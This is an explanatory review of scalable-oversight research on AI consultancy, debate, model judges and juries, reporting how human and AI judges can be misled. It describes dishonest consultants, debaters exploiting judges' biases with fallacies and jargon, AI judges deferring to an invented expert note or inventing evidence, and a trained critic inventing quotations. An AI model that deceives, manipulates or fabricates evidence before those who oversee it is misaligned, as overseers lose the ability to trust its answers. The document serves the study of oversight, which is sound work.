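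The suggestions made participants move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. They may have added work and distracted people from their own ideas about what to check. A current model might write better suggestions than this version of GPT-4, from June 2023. But if a model misses a fact when answering a question, it may miss it again when suggesting what to check. A designer could ask for checks whose results would depend on which of the two answers is right and discard the rest, just as analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses discard evidence that doesn't help distinguish between hypotheses.

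Pay may also have mattered. The first 67 participants received a flat fee, and those with suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% compared with 74%). The other 39 received an extra $15 for each right answer and could stop early once they felt sure. Suggestions made no significant difference in that group, but it was smaller and the researchers had changed several things at once. Even with the bonus, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

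### Reading arguments for both answers

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested an aid closer to considering the opposite. They gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5 but not search the web. Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

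People were right 55% of the time before talking to GPT-3.5. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than GPT-3.5 alone, which was right 75% of the time.

The arguments made people less inclined to adopt GPT-3.5's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This result is more promising than the suggestions in the main experiment, but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which each participant saw only one wrong answer. The two opposing analyses in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study had no clear effect of this kind.

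Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In about 40, people pieced the answer together from its replies or noticed contradictions in them. But people ended up without the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where GPT-3.5 had been right. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model that makes the same mistake every time.

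### What an earlier success may have measured

The preliminary experiment followed up a more encouraging result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which used a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, then test whether the participants can use the model to get reliable answers without expert help. In this study, participants used an Anthropic chatbot to answer four-option exam questions from many subjects, and questions about stories they had only five minutes to read.

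| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants said their questioning techniques helped. One said that asking for individual facts before asking for an answer helped them "not get primed into believing false answers".

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People did best when they sent no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong.

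A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. People would score about 57% on four-option questions by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. With simple prompting, the model also scored 57%. If people kept the answers they knew and copied the model on the other 57% of questions, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%, without judging any arguments. This assumes that the model was equally accurate on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't.

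Under this strategy, people improve on the model only where they know an answer and it does not:

gain over the model = share of answers the person knows × model's error rate

That is about 18 percentage points (43% × 43%) for the 2022 model, but only 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. People would correct none of the model's mistakes on questions beyond their own knowledge.

Conversation length is weak evidence for this account, because people probably ask more about hard questions and also get more of those questions wrong. The pattern did not appear for the stories, whose answers people could not have known in advance. Participants often asked the model for quotes from the stories and checked them against the text, so at least part of the gain on the stories may have come from real checking.

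Bowman and colleagues were cautious about their results too. For each task, they left out one participant who had done better alone than the model, so they analysed only four. They also showed participants the right answer after every question. Real overseers would not have those answers, though participants' accuracy hardly improved with practice. Access to the model raised people's confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Even when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

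### Open consultancy as the standard to beat

Many tests of oversight methods compare the new method with consultancy, in which an AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always agrees with the AI scores 50%. In open consultancy the AI picks the answer, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. A new method that brings judges to 70% looks successful compared with consultancy with assigned answers, but if the AI is right 75% of the time when it picks, the judges would do better to copy its answer.

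Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it. Elasky and colleagues later tested model critics, some of which beat open consultancy, but the judges were also models.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a more demanding version in which developers train the AI to be as convincing as possible. He argued that if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, this training will push the AI towards true answers. A commenter on the post doubted that this holds for a lone expert, who could give a layperson plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. Recchia and colleagues' aids failed to beat even an AI that was not trained to persuade.

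Another commenter, who had worked on debate experiments, defended the half-right design. If the AI is right 90% of the time, judges can score 90% just by deferring to it, which leaves little room to detect differences between methods. A method that corrected half of the AI's mistakes without introducing new ones would add 25 percentage points if the AI was right half the time, but only 5 if it was right 90% of the time.

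However, mistakes that an AI is told to make may be easier to spot than its own. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that AI judges were less accurate when an AI consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one, perhaps partly because models choose wrong answers mainly on hard questions. But those are the mistakes a user has to catch. Judges who know that an AI is right only half the time also have good reason to be sceptical, so their results may not carry over to an AI they trust.

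### When the judge knows or guesses the verdict

An AI's answer can bias judges even when it is hidden, if they can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone checking a powerful model's claim to be aligned with human values. The evaluator knows what the model will say, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things or because their employer hopes the claim is true. The researchers call this implicit consultancy. They suggest showing judges the model's answer at the start of some experiments, to test whether an oversight method still works on people who are already biased.

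*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of AI judges, which assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software. The judges could run code and query databases to check the work. They assessed each task once without a note and again with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts on a set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination, but still failed the work because of the expert's supposed verdict.

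In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful switches and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Two open-weight models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The Claude models made more harmful switches when they investigated longer, but this may be because harder cases need more investigation, as with the long conversations in the exam experiment.

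The judges could not know that the expert was invented, so some deference was reasonable. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.6 switched its verdict, with and without four attempted remedies.

| | Helpful switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Note alone | 30% | 18% |
| Warning that earlier verdicts may be unreliable | 12% | 5% |
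| Judge must cite evidence for each requirement | 19% | 16% |
| Advice based on the judge's past work | 13% | 8% |
| Second review of "fail" verdicts | 29% | 16% |

Even without a remedy, Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict more often when the note was right than when it was wrong. The warning prevented more harmful switches than any other remedy, but it also removed most of the helpful ones. On these figures, the warning improves overall accuracy only if the judge's first verdicts are wrong less than about 42% of the time. Losing the helpful switches may matter less than it seems, because only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. Many of the others may have been deference to a note that happened to be right. Brown and colleagues want judges to accept an earlier verdict only when their own investigation confirms it.

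## Debate between two AIs before judges with prior beliefs

People who check an AI's answer on their own may look in the wrong place, find no contradiction, and take that as support for the answer. In a debate, a second AI has a reason to find the contradiction and show it to them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts as rewards in training, as in the experiments with critics, but a debate can also present conflicting evidence to someone who has to make a decision.

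### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to sustain

The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to sustain. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,000 figures, and the judge has time to check only one figure. The honest AI asks its opponent for the subtotals of the first 500 and the last 500. These must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is also false. The honest AI picks a false subtotal and asks its opponent to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single figure, which the judge can check. The dishonest AI has the harder task because it must keep inventing numbers that add up, when its opponent only has to pick a false one each round.

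Few questions split into parts so neatly. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent cannot find the faulty step, even though it can tell the argument is wrong. If the opponent finds the flaw, the judge still has to recognise it.

A simple model shows how much depends on the judge. Each debater makes one central claim, and the other attacks it. The judge accepts a valid attack on the false claim with probability r, and an invalid attack on the true claim with probability f. The judge sides with the debater whose claim survives, and tosses a coin if both claims survive or neither does. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently,

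P(right verdict) = ½ + ½(r − f)

With r at 80% and f at 30%, the judge is right 75% of the time. More eloquent debaters could raise both numbers, and if they raise them equally, the judge is no more accurate. The premise amounts to a prediction that r will stay well above f even when both debaters are very skilled. The judge learns nothing from the fact that a debater objects, just as with an assigned devil's advocate.

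### Human debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate mainly with people in place of AIs. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story and argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments and the short quotes that debaters chose to reveal. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with a single human consultant.

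The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent could have quoted it. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning. A designer could prevent this by requiring another round after every change of mind.

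Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters (judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so poorly that judges were more accurate when it did so (87%) than when it argued for right ones (74%).

These judges also had no opinions to overcome. Since the stories were fiction, nearly all the judges began close to 50% on each question.

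### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had judges assess claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. From a survey of 650 people in the United States, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less effectively than surgical masks.

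Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer and was told that winning mattered more than complete honesty. The AIs could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation, but the judges could not read the sources. Finally, the judges answered again.

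Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, based on 448 sessions of each. The rates of helpful and harmful switches, calculated from the published percentages, explain the difference.

| What judges heard | Helpful switches (of judges wrong at first) | Harmful switches (of judges right at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
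| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 62 of 83 (75%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 17 of 90 (19%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| All consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

A consultant arguing for the correct answer persuaded three-quarters of the judges who disagreed with it, while one arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half, so judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did overall but talked judges out of a correct answer half as often. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from protecting judges who were already right.

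Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' from 59% to 64%. When a wrong consultant contradicted a correct judgment, mainstream judges gave way 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Sceptics may have been warier of what a chatbot told them about COVID-19. However, the difference between the two groups in how they responded to the two formats was not statistically significant either.

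The groups' first judgments were also almost equally accurate. General scepticism about vaccines and masks apparently had little effect on how accurately people judged these particular claims, so the experiment tested entrenched beliefs less severely than you would expect from how the judges were selected.

A more serious problem is that the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. After the consultancy sessions, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first judgments were only slightly more accurate, but people who weigh arguments carefully might also have resisted a wrong consultant. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

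Debate also made judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Both starting scores were worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%, so the judges were overconfident before they heard any arguments. Their confidence was much more misleading after consultancy.

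The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. They gained most from a consultant arguing for the correct answer and lost most from one arguing for the wrong answer, while the effects of debate varied less. This pattern fits the human results on COVID-19 but does not show whether debate would help people with strong views on climate change.

### Unfamiliar science questions

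*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

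In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told debaters to keep to one consistent general view of the topic, so the dishonest one had to go on denying that Concorde worked. According to the 2018 proposal, liars should face this difficulty.

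Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 in the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. A group guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

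This comparison leaves out another 232 people in the study who read debates in the same way and answered again before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

| | Helpful switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (324 people) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The results resemble those for COVID-19. Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of mistaken people as debate did, but it misled far more of those who were right. People in the consultancy experiment were no more likely to change their minds when they were wrong than when they were right, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in the main debate experiment, from 58 to 68. The experiments were separate surveys, and pay averaged about £11 an hour for consultancy and £17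 for debate, so differences in effort may explain part of the gap in results.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. For example, someone might learn from the debate about the 1970s ban that supersonic airliners had existed, and then work out that a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight and not a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers point out that the 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so it is compatible with no transfer.

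### Model judges

Model judges gained less. When not told to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also told models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. When given false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The models were partly following an instruction to play a role, so these results are weak evidence about how a model would treat its own mistakes.

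Rahman and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o, which reached 78.5% accuracy with debate when given the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. The participants reached 70.1%. The beliefs given to the model may have been weaker in this study, or easier for it to set aside.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Michael's judges could not see the story, and most people know little about mirror-image molecules. The larger models probably knew the relevant facts already, so a debate added little information but still gave them a well-argued case for the wrong answer. This could also explain why two opposing analyses had no clear effect in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, where raters could search the web themselves.

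A judge's weakness may also affect how long a debate should be. When Kenton and colleagues used debate in training, letting the solver reply to its critic helped a deliberately weakened judge more than a normal one. The solver trained under the weakened judge with this reply was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without it.

### When the AI is usually right

Both human studies of AI debate compared it with an advisor that was wrong half the time. An AI that chose its own answer, as in open consultancy, would usually do better than that. The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. After hearing a right consultant, judges gave the right answer 83.9% of the time, and after hearing a wrong one, 37.4%. If those figures stayed the same, the results for consultants of different accuracy would be:

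| Share of answers the consultant gets right | Judge hears the consultant | Judge copies the consultant | Judge hears a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate loses its advantage once the consultant is right about 70% of the time. In practice this figure would shift, because people would put more trust in a consultant with a good record, and its mistakes would tend to be on harder claims.

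The gap was even larger on the science questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.9% of them correctly without a debate, so someone who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates between two copies of a more capable model. Because both sides got equal time, a skilled debater argued for the wrong answer on every question, including those the AI could have answered correctly on its own.

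Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for an AI that might mislead people on purpose. An AI with a good record on questions people can check may still be dishonest on questions they can't, and a consultant that is wrong half the time tests what happens if people trust such an AI. On this view, debate gives up some accuracy with an honest AI in exchange for protection against a dishonest one. How much accuracy to give up depends on how likely dishonesty is and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

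A judge can also combine the debate with the AI's record. Suppose an AI's own answers are right 90% of the time, and debates alone lead judges to the right answer 70% of the time. If the debate goes against the AI's answer, and the two kinds of error are independent, the odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to about 3.9:1, a probability of 79%. The judge should still accept the answer unless this debate produced much stronger evidence than most do. To reason this way, the judge has to know which answer is the AI's, and an interface that presents the two sides as equals hides this.

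Debate can still help when judges are too trusting. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model defended its own answer before a weaker model acting as judge. In most of their errors, the judges accepted wrong answers, and an opponent is well suited to reducing such errors.

### Exploiting judges' errors

Debaters who are rewarded for winning may learn to exploit judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of doing this, using detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people who had not read the stories each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had one side repeat its opening framing of the case, commit logical fallacies, use technical jargon or lengthen its argument with an extra supporting reason. That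 side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

The slanted style shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so people were about 17 points more likely to choose a side when it used the style than when its opponent did. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. The average may overstate how well such techniques usually work, because the researchers kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none the other way.

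If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects may roughly cancel out. The danger is greater if a trick helps liars more than honest debaters, as when a liar uses a fallacy in place of evidence that an honest debater would have. The study did not find such a difference, and its debaters used the techniques because the researchers told them to. But training can produce similar behaviour without instruction, as when Kenton's critic learned to quibble over wording and invent quotations.

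Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first could just have been easier. Having each side speak first in half of the debates on every story would separate the two explanations.

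Only 30% of participants correctly identified the slanted side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is weak evidence that warning judges about rhetoric would help, because participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict. Someone who had just rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. The gap may exist simply because the stories contained physical evidence that pointed to the culprit. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checklists that have judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide.

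### Juries

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. In a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting systematic errors in judgment, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting the existing answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. After the debate, weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups than simple majority voting. An advantage for weighting is still plausible, because judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time,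 compared with 61% for all judges.

Part of the larger gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

q²(3 − 2q)

If a debate raises each judge's accuracy from 45% to 60%, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 43% to 65%. A majority vote is less accurate than the individual judges when they are usually wrong, and more accurate when they are usually right.

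For the same reason, a jury can make a misleading argument more effective. If the argument fools 70% of people, three independent jurors deciding by majority vote will reach the wrong verdict 78% of the time, and seven will do so 87% of the time. More jurors help only if most of them see through the argument. Most members of a diverse jury could do so if the argument doesn't work on different kinds of people, but adding jurors similar to those it fools would make a wrong verdict more likely.

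The experiments with model juries fit this account. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it from 58% to 64% in juries of seven varied judges. The varied judges differed both in the underlying model and in the personal background they were told to adopt, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one when the models were identical, but more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the judges were varied.

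Discussion did not improve people's judgments. Groups of two to four discussed a debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because groups in which the majority had started with true beliefs abandoned those beliefs. On this evidence, an organisation that uses several judges should collect their votes and confidence ratings before they talk to one another, and should not require them to agree.
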